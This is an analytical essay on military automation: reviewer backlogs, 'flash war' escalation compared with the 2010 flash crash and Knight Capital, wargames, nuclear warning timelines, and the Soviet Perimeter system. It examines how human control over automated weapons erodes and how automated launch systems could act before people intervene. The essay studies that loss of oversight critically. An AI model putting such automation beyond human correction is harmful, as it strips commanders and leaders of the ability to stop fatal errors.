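If a system makes a recommendation every 10 seconds and a proper review takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can check only two of the six recommendations that arrive each minute. The backlog grows by four a minute, or 240 an hour. Two more reviewers would be enough to keep up, but Hill and Gerras expect everyone else to be overloaded too in a major war.

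Hill and Gerras give three examples of improvisation. People may approve recommendations in bundles, so they no longer know what each decision contains. They may accept whatever the AI recommends. They may also change the system's settings without permission, for example to let it handle more decisions automatically. The person who is officially in the loop is then at best on the loop in practice. Hill and Gerras conclude that military AI able to make lethal decisions without human intervention is "probably inevitable".

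The first two steps are persuasive when the enemy sets the pace, as in a missile attack. They apply less well to planned strikes, because a commander can usually slow those down. The third step is a prediction about how people will behave, and the evidence for it is weaker. Hill and Gerras rely on psychological theory, a comedy scene about workers on a speeding conveyor belt, and the Gaza testimony. Their quotation about 20 seconds per target matches the one in the magazine investigations, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

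Removing the person would clear the backlog but leave some of the other problems in place. The Patriot system would still have classified the Tornado as a missile, and nobody would have been there to doubt it. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to limit the risk to people might make more compassionate choices than a person assisted by AI, but they offer no test of this. Their argument is strongest as a warning that an officer with a growing backlog may have much less control than the official procedure implies.

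### What training, displays and workload can change

The West Point results give some support to keeping people in control, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. But training can also teach the wrong habit. The Patriot crew trusted their system because they had learned to. Telling a crew about a danger is not enough either. Stark's captain attended an intelligence briefing about Iraqi attack flights the day before an Iraqi pilot hit his ship. Crews would probably benefit more from exercises in which the system sometimes misclassifies a contact, because they would have to practise catching the error.

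Better displays could shorten the time needed to understand a situation. The large screens used by the captain of the Vincennes and his main advisers could not show an aircraft's height in real time. Crowe suggested adding a label showing whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". He also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from everything else.

More information on a screen isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs prompt people to check the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

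The captain of Vincennes would also have benefited from a lighter workload. During the seven minutes before he fired, he was fighting small boats, one of his ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots. He had moved his best air-defence officer to sit beside him as an adviser, which left a less experienced officer in charge of the team tracking the aircraft. Crist thought this removed a check on the information the captain received. A crew could avoid some of these problems by assigning one experienced person to watch only the air picture.

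In the earlier example, suppose a lighter workload cuts noticing from 4 seconds to 2, a clearer display cuts understanding from 5 to 2, and practice cuts deciding from 2 to 1. The total delay falls from 12 seconds to 6, and the number of engagements before the stop falls from six to three. These savings are invented, but even halving the delay leaves three engagements that could be mistakes.

Human reaction time limits any further improvement. People can control a system as fast as the quickest vehicle protection only through limits they set before switching it on. At one engagement a minute, the original 12-second delay would usually be short enough for someone to stop the system before its next shot.

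## Could automated forces start or widen a war before leaders can stop them?

If a supervisor is too slow to stop a single automated weapon, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner full of passengers. The danger could be greater if both sides' weapons are automated, because each side's systems could react to the other's mistakes. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", in which these reactions escalate the fighting faster than people can intervene.

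Scharre made the case in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and later in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. It has four premises:

1. Armed forces gain from reacting faster than their rivals, so they hand more decisions to machines.
2. Opposing machines interact in ways that neither side has tested.
3. Mistakes build on each other faster than people can intervene.
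4. By the time leaders understand what has happened, they have little choice but to go on fighting.

Scharre mostly implies the fourth premise, by asking how anyone would end a war that happens at superhuman speed. Without that premise, a flash war would be a short and damaging accident. He doesn't think large-scale fighting at that speed is close, and told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades. His main evidence that such fighting could happen comes from the stock market.

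### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The blog Can Turtles Fly reproduces the report's summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The summary gives the time of the worst of the fall to the second.

Share prices had already dropped that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, with people entering some of the orders by hand.

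The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, and other middlemen. High-frequency traders rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they began selling hard. Their trades added to the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 but ended up holding only about 200 more, while the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

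At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in saying so, but the SEC and CFTC (2010), in slides they presented that May, also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause helped without anyone finding the program or switching it off.

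Individual shares had a second crisis. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop after a sharp fall so that staff could check the data. When those firms stopped buying, some sellers found no genuine offers, and a few shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 level.

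The two kinds of pause had different effects because the exchange stopped trading for everyone at once, whereas each firm stopped only its own trading. Similarly, a country that pauses alone in a war stops only its own forces, and its rival can keep shooting.

American prosecutors needed five years after the crash to bring a charge, even though they had electronic records of the orders involved. In 2015 they charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with placing large orders that he never meant to complete, which they said had contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty the following year. A leader would have only hours to work out who started a clash at sea.

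### Knight Capital, 2012

The programs in the 2010 crash mostly did what their owners intended, but Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how it happened.

A technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. On that server, a signal meant for the new software activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

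Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they didn't usually read such messages. Senior employees saw a large position building up as trading began. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them.

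The Knight case is good evidence for Scharre's third premise. Knight owned the system and could see that something was wrong, yet its staff took 45 minutes to stop it, and one of their attempted fixes made the problem worse. Much of the delay came from trying to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. A ship's crew can switch off a gun without knowing why it misfired, but they may be reluctant to do so if they think a missile is coming.

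### How far the comparison goes

Markets resemble automated warfare in that rivals gain an advantage from speed, keep their programs secret and don't see how those programs interact until the stakes are real. The crash also shows that a dangerous loop can arise without sophisticated AI. The fund's program followed a simple rule about trading volume.

But stock markets have rules for halting trading. In June 2010 the SEC approved one that stops trading in a share for five minutes, on every American exchange, if its price has moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Scharre points out that war has no equivalent, since nobody can impose a pause on both sides. Nor can anyone reverse a death the way exchanges can cancel trades. Falling prices also eventually attract bargain hunters, whose buying pushes prices back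 up, whereas damage in battle may make one side either cautious or eager for revenge.

Other differences make war safer than the comparison with trading suggests. A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost. A warship may carry only eight anti-ship missiles, and each takes time to reach its target. Warships therefore can't attack at anything like Knight's rate of 1,500 trades a second, although programs attacking a computer network might.

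### Do rivals have to keep up?

Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. The answer depends on how much a side could gain by acting first.

Suppose two ships are about to fight, and each can fire one salvo with a probability *p* of disabling the other. If they fire together, each has a probability *p* of being disabled. If one fires first, the other can reply only if it survives, so the first ship's risk falls to *p*(1 − *p*). The advantage of firing first is

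***p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²**

With *p* at 80 per cent, firing first cuts a ship's risk from 80 per cent to 16. With *p* at 20 per cent, the risk falls only from 20 to 16. Speed therefore helps a lot when a salvo is likely to succeed, but little when defences are strong or the target is hard to find. The calculation also assumes that the fight will happen anyway, whereas a captain who fires first on a false alarm starts a fight that might never have happened.

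Armed forces have reasons besides speed to delegate decisions to weapons. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island because jamming could cut off communication with them. Such weapons would act alone even if no rival had faster ones.

Commanders can also lose influence while keeping their formal authority. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine which targets and courses of action a commander sees when time is short. Ariga (2026) writes in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* that a missile warning over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through several layers of automated processing before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another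 place to interfere with it.

The first premise is sound for air defence and plausible for drones that lose contact with their operators. It is weaker for decisions about whether to fight. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces can choose how they use automation and that human control matters most for managing escalation. A government can order its officers to defend themselves without starting a war, and he doubts that a machine would understand such an ambiguous order as well as a person does.

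### Nobody can rehearse with the enemy

A navy can test its software against its own drones and missiles, but not against a rival's secret software. David Parnas, a computer scientist, raised this problem in the 1980s when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned defence against ballistic missiles. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, recounts his objections in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*.

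Parnas argued that the software would have to contain assumptions about enemy weapons, some of which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Armed forces normally correct mistaken assumptions in the field, and programmers have flown by helicopter to Navy ships to do it. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

The second premise is therefore the easiest to accept, but an untested encounter doesn't have to escalate. Today's automatic air defences mostly shoot at things flying towards them. If one ship's system shoots down the other's missile, the second ship's defences have nothing new to shoot at. The exchange continues only if someone has also authorised a system to fire back at the ship that launched the missile. A flash war at sea depends on rules like this at least as much as on the speed of the weapons.

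Uncrewed craft could create many more chances for a mistake. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the United States and China both plan to send large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft into the Pacific. It describes a study, based on a tabletop game run by the Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Scharre works, that urged Washington to take the lead in writing rules to prevent collisions. The two countries also have trouble reading each other's military signals. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, warned that misunderstandings could lead to a major conflict as new technologies enter service.

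### What wargames have found

No two countries have fought a flash war, so researchers have turned to war games. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known one for RAND, an American research institute, and reported the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. As Yuna Wong described it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every country had AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause equally fast escalation.

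They had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the game escalated until people died, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". The machines had escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve. This could be dangerous in a real crisis, because a government that threatens an opponent by giving its weapons more freedom also makes it harder for its own officers to hold back. The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signs that the other side wants to calm things down.

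RAND calls the study exploratory. The weapons were imagined, so the results depended partly on assumptions about how they would behave. RAND also ran no matching game without fast machines, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from speed. The game helps show how a flash war might start, but not how likely one is.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a more controlled test from 2023. The researchers gave 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience the role of "Green State", which had to protect a small ally from a nuclear-armed rival. They randomly split the players into one group that knew how advanced the rival's AI was and one that did not. The players did not know that the researchers had scripted the rival to escalate in each of the three rounds.

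The two groups did not differ significantly in their early strategy, their choice of military targets or their estimates of the nuclear risk. Both looked for diplomatic ways out. But in the third round, after large conventional attacks, the group that did not know about the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response, hoping that a decisive blow would make up for what they didn't know.

That result could be due to chance. The researchers reported about six comparisons between the groups, which would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive if they used the common 5 per cent threshold and the comparisons were independent. With only 29 players, they could also have missed a real difference in another comparison.

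The larger problem is that CSIS tested only how people respond to information about a rival's AI. The players had time to talk, and no machine fired before they finished. The game therefore casts doubt on the claim that AI makes leaders more aggressive, but it didn't test what happens when weapons act before leaders know about it. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) has a similar limit, since it compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis with those of language models.

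A game that tested the third premise directly would have to vary only the speed of the machines and be repeated with many teams. An essay in War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, calls for wargames designed this way, as experiments that researchers can run at scale.

### The case against a flash war

The fourth premise has the most evidence against it. Iraq apologised after attacking USS Stark in 1987, and the United States did not retaliate. A year later, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Iran did not widen its war with Iraq in response, and about two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire plan. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, and said that killing 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

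In each case a leader had time to decide what the incident meant, and chose restraint. A flash war can happen only if leaders lack that time or don't want to stop the fighting. Leaders don't always want to stop it. In August 1964 President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours of a reported attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress authorised him to use force three days later. The attack almost certainly never happened. Machines could give leaders more false reports like this one, but a person would still have to order the next step.

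Armies are also slow. Even with automation, an invasion requires ships, fuel, ammunition and weeks of movement. If two patrols destroy each other in a minute, the nearest large reinforcements may still be hours or days away, and leaders can order them to stop.

Lindsay doubts that armed forces will ever fight at machine speed or automate war on the scale that Scharre imagines. He argues that commercial AI benefits from plenty of data, many chances to practise and reliable institutions, but wars are rare and confusing, and the enemy tries to mislead. Automation also tends to create more work for people, who have to maintain the systems, supply data and deal with failures.

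The American campaign against Iran in 2026 makes that joke seem less apt for tasks like sorting intelligence, but much of the friction remains, including the 72-hour planning cycle for air missions. Lindsay's argument is less reassuring about the first minute of a clash, because automatic defences don't depend on the elaborate organisation that AI needs to plan a campaign.

Other sceptics think the discussion exaggerates the importance of technology. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype about how military AI will transform relations between great powers. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology typically contributes to the failure of deterrence but is not the main cause. It found the greatest risk where several technologies together worsen an existing source of conflict.

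Given these objections, machines alone are unlikely to start a large war between countries at peace. The objections are much weaker reasons to rule out a brief automatic battle during a crisis, when leaders are already suspicious and have moved their forces close together. Such a battle could kill hundreds of people and leave leaders with a much harder decision than before.

### Where the danger is greatest

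The risk is highest where loaded weapons are close to their targets and firing first brings a large advantage. Rival warships fit this description, since they often shadow each other in disputed waters and can lose hundreds of sailors to one or two missiles.

Cyberattacks have no missile flight time and don't use up ammunition. NotPetya, a destructive program released against Ukraine in June 2017, spread to companies around the world within hours. The United States and Britain didn't publicly blame Russia until the following February, and neither retaliated with force. Working out who is responsible for a cyberattack takes time, which also gives leaders time to decide how to respond. A government that let its software attack back automatically would lose that time, and it might hit an innocent country whose computers the attacker had used.

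An attack on military networks could be worse than one on companies. Some players in the CSIS game worried that cutting a rival's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice less reliable.

Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-powered microwaves, reach their targets almost instantly. A laser beam covers 10 kilometres in about 33 millionths of a second, while a missile at 700 metres per second takes 14 seconds. The target's crew has no incoming weapon to track or shoot down. But a laser usually has to stay on one spot for seconds to burn through, and cloud or the horizon can block the beam. Dazzling a ship's sensors is easier, and the crew would then have to guess whether an attack was coming, perhaps with their automatic defences less able to recognise one. No two navies have used lasers against each other in battle, so this danger is more speculative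 than the others.

### A naval encounter on a clock

The following hypothetical encounter takes place in a crisis like the one in the Hoover Institution (2023) brief for a US–China simulation, in which China holds a large exercise around Taiwan and the United States sends a carrier group to the area. Two rival destroyers, A and B, are 20 kilometres apart. Each carries eight anti-ship missiles that fly at 300 metres per second, so a missile would take 67 seconds to reach the other ship.

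Both captains have switched on automatic defences. Each has also authorised the ship to fire two missiles back if it detects one coming from the other destroyer, which is riskier. Detection takes one second, and each system needs six seconds to react, the same as the Rapier air-defence system. The supervisors need 12 seconds to intervene, as in the earlier example.

| Time | What happens | Where a person could stop it |
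|---|---|---|
| Hours before | The captains choose their distance and firing rules | Either captain can leave automatic return fire switched off |
| 0 s | A's system mistakes B's drone for a missile | A's supervisor has only 6 seconds |
| 6 s | A fires at the drone, roughly in B's direction | Too late for this shot |
| 7 s | B's system detects A's missile | B's supervisor has only 6 seconds |
| 13 s | B fires two missiles at A | Too late for these two |
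| 20 s | A fires two missiles at B | A's supervisor may just be in time |
| 27–62 s | The ships take turns until both have fired all eight | Either supervisor can stop the remaining salvos |
| 80 s | B's first missiles reach A | Only A's defences can stop them |
| Minutes | Both crews assess the damage, and other ships ask for orders | Captains and fleet commanders can order a ceasefire |
| Hours | Reinforcements move and leaders receive reports | Leaders can hold back forces and contact each other |

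If nobody intervenes, the ships launch 16 anti-ship missiles in 49 seconds, and the last one leaves 18 seconds before the first can hit anything. Each salvo triggers the next, much as heavier trading made the fund's program sell faster in 2010. The exchange stops because both ships have run out of anti-ship missiles.

A's supervisor sees A's own missile launch at 6 seconds and, after thinking for 12 seconds, could end the exchange early by switching off return fire at 18 seconds, two seconds before A's first salvo. But B's missiles appear on the screen at 14 seconds. If the supervisor then starts again and thinks about the new threat for 12 seconds, the decision comes at 26 seconds, six seconds after the salvo.

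Holding fire would be less dangerous for A than its captain might fear, because A would still have more than a minute to defend itself against two missiles. If each defensive shot has an 80 per cent chance of working and A gets three at each missile, it has about a 98 per cent chance of stopping both. Faster missiles or a larger salvo would make waiting more dangerous. At 700 metres per second, B's missiles would arrive in 29 seconds instead of 67.

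The choice the captain made hours earlier matters far more than anything the supervisor does. If B's crew had to approve return fire, the automatic part of the encounter would end with the loss of a drone. B could still leave its defences on automatic in case A's missile was heading for the ship.

After the first two minutes, people can act at every level, but their information may be incomplete or wrong. B's records would correctly show that A launched a missile towards it without warning, while A's would correctly show that B fired the first missiles aimed at a ship. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Pentagon at first repeated the crew's mistaken claim that the airliner had been descending.

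Leaders would have hours to compare such accounts if they were willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined.

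## Does AI shorten or lengthen the time for a nuclear decision?

Leaders may have hours to compare accounts after a clash at sea, but in Blair's timeline a president has about seven minutes to respond to an ICBM attack. Software could add to that time by doing the staff work faster. AI could also shorten the time, because a country that expects a fast attack on its missiles or leaders may launch before any nuclear warhead is on the way, or may let a machine launch for it.

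### What software could speed up

In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the missiles at minute 1 and the president's briefing starts at minute 9. Warning teams use three of the eight minutes in between to judge the signal, and staff use the other five to get the president and advisers on the phone. If software cut the eight minutes to three, the one-minute briefing would end at minute 5 instead of minute 10. The time left to decide would grow from seven minutes to

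**27 − 5 − 10 = 12 minutes**

| Step | Blair's time | Could software speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 min after liftoff | Hardly, because the satellite has to see the engine's heat first |
| Judging the warning | 3 min | Yes, by comparing the signal with known launches and faults |
| Getting the president on a call | 5 min | Partly, but a person still has to wake up and reach a secure phone |
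| Briefing | 1 min | A little, by preparing the summary |
| Radar confirmation | Between minutes 10 and 15 | No, because the missiles have to climb into view |
| Authenticating, sending and checking the order | 5 min | A little, though some of the delay is a safeguard |
| Launching the ICBMs | 5 min | No, because they leave their silos in a fixed sequence |

The assumed five-minute saving is generous, because even instant assessment would save only three minutes. At least two of the five minutes would have to come from reaching the president sooner, which officers could do without AI, as Kehler expects them to in a massive surprise attack.

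In *Out of the Loop* (2025), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz report the optimistic view that better early warning could give leaders time to consider a response carefully. In Blair's timeline, though, all five extra minutes would come before the radar data arrived, so the president would still have only two to seven minutes with both satellite and radar data. The president could use the extra minutes to go through the options or try to reach Moscow, but a president who refuses to act on satellite data alone would gain much less than the five-minute figure suggests.

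The early briefing would also contain less information, because it would start at minute 4, when some of the missiles could still be under power. An ICBM's course can change until its engines stop, so even perfect software could give only a rough idea of where those missiles would land.

Calling the president sooner also gives staff less time to rule out false alarms. The alarm of November 1979 lasted about six minutes, and the conference about the Kurile missiles in March 1980 took five. On Blair's schedule, the president joins the call eight minutes after detection, so staff would probably have settled both cases by then. On the faster schedule, the president would have joined after three minutes. To avoid involving the president in such cases, the software would have to be better than the staff at dismissing false alarms, as well as faster.

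### When nobody can check the answer

Amoroso and colleagues question the benefit of faster warning software because someone has to check its output. That check would use up part of the twelve minutes. A two-minute check would leave the president ten minutes, and a five-minute check would leave seven, no more than before.

Officers could skip the check and keep the extra minutes, but they would then be relying on an answer they don't understand. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries most about "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks the risk of giving a machine launch authority is well understood and the practice fairly easy to forbid. He is more concerned about AI that influences a leader's view of the crisis without the leader knowing.

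Officers can become falsely confident by counting the same evidence twice. An AI that reports an attack after studying infrared images relies on the same satellite as the original warning, so its agreement is much weaker evidence than a radar track. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could be worse, because officers would no longer see when the two sources disagreed.

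The AI would also have very little to learn from, because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train it on tests and simulations. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that programs that learn from data are harder to understand than ones that follow written rules, and may make different mistakes.

Errors can also start far from the warning system. Suppose an image-recognition program misclassifies fuel lorries as missile launchers, and a language model summarises this as the enemy dispersing its nuclear forces. The warning staff might then put the odds of an attack at 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10,000. With the invented sensor figures from the discussion of false alarms, a single satellite alarm would then lead them to judge an attack ten times as likely as no attack, when they should have judged it one-tenth as likely.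 Shanahan calls errors that spread this way "cascading effects", and wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

### How much AI is in nuclear command?

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought AI's spread into neighbouring systems was all but certain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and a very large number of conventional sensors and networks feed or could feed into them. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept the authority.

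Language models have since spread through ordinary military work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pentagon's December 2025 announcement of a generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, and a Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Neither example is a nuclear command system, but both are the kind of neighbouring use that Shanahan had in mind.

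*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) discusses automated launch as something a country might do, and names no country that has given AI the authority to launch. Most nuclear states have also promised in some form to keep people in control. But governments keep the details of their launch systems secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance.

### Fear of losing the deterrent

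A country under missile attack has until the warheads land to launch its ICBMs. In a conventional war, it may have until it loses the ability to retaliate, and AI could make that happen sooner. Shanahan gives the example of an enemy using AI to track the country's mobile missile launchers and submarines, the forces most likely to survive a first strike.

Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and thinks it needs five to deter its enemy. If conventional strikes destroy 10 per cent of the remaining launchers every hour, it will be down to five in about 13 hours. If AI helps the attacker find launchers faster and the losses rise to 30 per cent an hour, it will take about four hours. The country's leaders might decide even sooner, because they wouldn't know exactly how many launchers were left or how quickly they were losing them.

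An attack on sensors shortens the time to decide by delaying the first warning. Without satellites, radars would give the first sign of an ICBM attack at minute 10 at the earliest. Assessing the warning, reaching the president and giving the briefing take nine minutes in Blair's timeline, so the briefing would end at minute 19, two minutes too late to launch all the ICBMs. If software cut the first two steps from eight minutes to three, the briefing would end at minute 14 and leave the president 27 − 14 − 10 = 3 minutes to decide. This scenario is the strongest case for faster staff work, although the president would be deciding on radar data alone.

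Attackers may have non-nuclear reasons to hit these sensors, since satellites that detect nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones. The victim of a cyberattack may not know whether the intruder is spying on a warning network or preparing to switch it off. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems and warning sensors among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

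Fear of a fast defeat could have a similar effect. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI may speed up conventional war so much that a government worries about losing its leaders before it can order retaliation. That government might launch early or automate its response. Shanahan adds that the belief that a rival is using AI in nuclear command could be destabilising by itself, so this fear can take hold even if the rival has done nothing.

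Recent experience is more reassuring. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and hit strategic bombers at several Russian bases in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons either time. Its silos and submarines were untouched, so it was far from losing its ability to retaliate. A country with a small arsenal could lose that ability much sooner. For larger powers, keeping it depends a great deal on whether AI can find submarines. Shanahan presents this as a possibility, but no navy has publicly shown it.

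### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union's answer to the fear of losing its leaders was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Someone in authority switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure from a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
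4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
5. That official could then start the launch.

Machines did the sensing, tested the link and transferred the authority, while people made the first and last decisions. It is less clear how much choice the last person had, since an officer who had just learned that the country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were dead might have treated the launch as a formality.

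The system followed fixed rules and did not need modern AI. It required a nuclear explosion, so a false radar track or a faulty chip alone could not have triggered it. An earthquake that cut communications might have met some of the conditions, but it would not have produced radiation.

Perimeter may even have given Soviet leaders more time. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the attack was real. Former Soviet officials made this argument to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose 2009 account Schwartz and Horowitz cite. However, leaders might not trust an untested machine enough to wait. Still, automation can lengthen a decision window if it removes the need to launch before impact. Perimeter may still be active in some form, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

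### Should the United States build one?

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand". New weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, they wrote, could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. They called this "attack-time compression". An enemy might then believe that it could kill the leadership and escape retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin proposed considering an AI system that would detect an attack and carry out responses chosen in advance, so that no enemy could count on striking too fast for the United States to respond.

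Critics should take the proposal's logic seriously. If an enemy really could prevent retaliation by striking fast enough, even a president with sound judgement would be a poor deterrent without time to use it.

Part of the argument depends on the weapon. Hypersonic gliders mainly take away radar confirmation rather than the first satellite warning. If a stealthy cruise missile escaped detection, an automatic system would have no warning to act on either, however fast its computers were, and could respond only after the explosion, as Perimeter was designed to do.

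American submarines can already respond after an explosion. The remaining danger is that nobody with authority survives to give them an order, which a government can make less likely with more robust communications and clear rules about who takes over. Schwartz and Horowitz favour strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike, which would also give other countries less reason to think such a strike could succeed.

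Critics also fear a launch by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz mention Petrov's false alarm and the flight-control software that contributed to two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They add that someone might hack an automated system, either to start a war or to stop a country from retaliating.

A simple comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an automated system lowers the yearly chance of a nuclear attack by *d*, because it makes retaliation more certain, and adds a yearly chance *f* of launching by mistake. It makes nuclear war less likely only if

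***d* > *f***

Lowther and McGiffin's case requires *d* to be fairly large, meaning that an enemy today has real hopes of escaping retaliation. Because the United States has submarines at sea, *d* is probably very small. Even a machine that launched by mistake only once in 10,000 years would have a 0.4 per cent chance of doing so over 40 years. No one could confirm a rate that low, because the test would need thousands of realistic attacks and false alarms. For the United States, the case against a dead hand seems to me much stronger than the case for one, but the choice is less clear-cut for a country with no submarines and a few missiles close to an enemy.

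### Using a machine to make a threat

Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant to ensure retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a country automates a nuclear threat to make others back down. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, since a leader can still decide against it at the last moment. Automating the threat removes that option unless the programmers build it in.

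The test used a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European NATO member if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its warning systems detected such an attack, while in the other, people would keep control. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

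The researchers ran the experiment three times, with 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. They asked each person to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and to say whether Britain should join the attack anyway.

In the first public sample, people's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat. The later War on the Rocks article gives a difference of more than 13 points, presumably from the second sample. Neither figure measures how many more people believed the threat.

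The automated threat also made respondents more cautious. In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed a British attack, compared with 10.9 per cent when humans kept control. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported attacking despite the automated threat.

The MPs were nine percentage points more likely to back down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Fear of an accident is a weaker explanation, because the MPs, unlike the public, did not expect more accidental launches under automation.

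Nine points is also a small difference in a sample of 117, about ten or eleven people. Each MP read both versions, in random order. Reading both gives a small sample more statistical power, but it also makes it easier for the MPs to guess what the researchers were studying.

The threat would probably be less convincing in a real crisis. People who read the story were told that the machine existed and was switched on. A real government would be reluctant to prove this by revealing its software, so other countries would suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small chance that the machine is real might be enough to frighten them.

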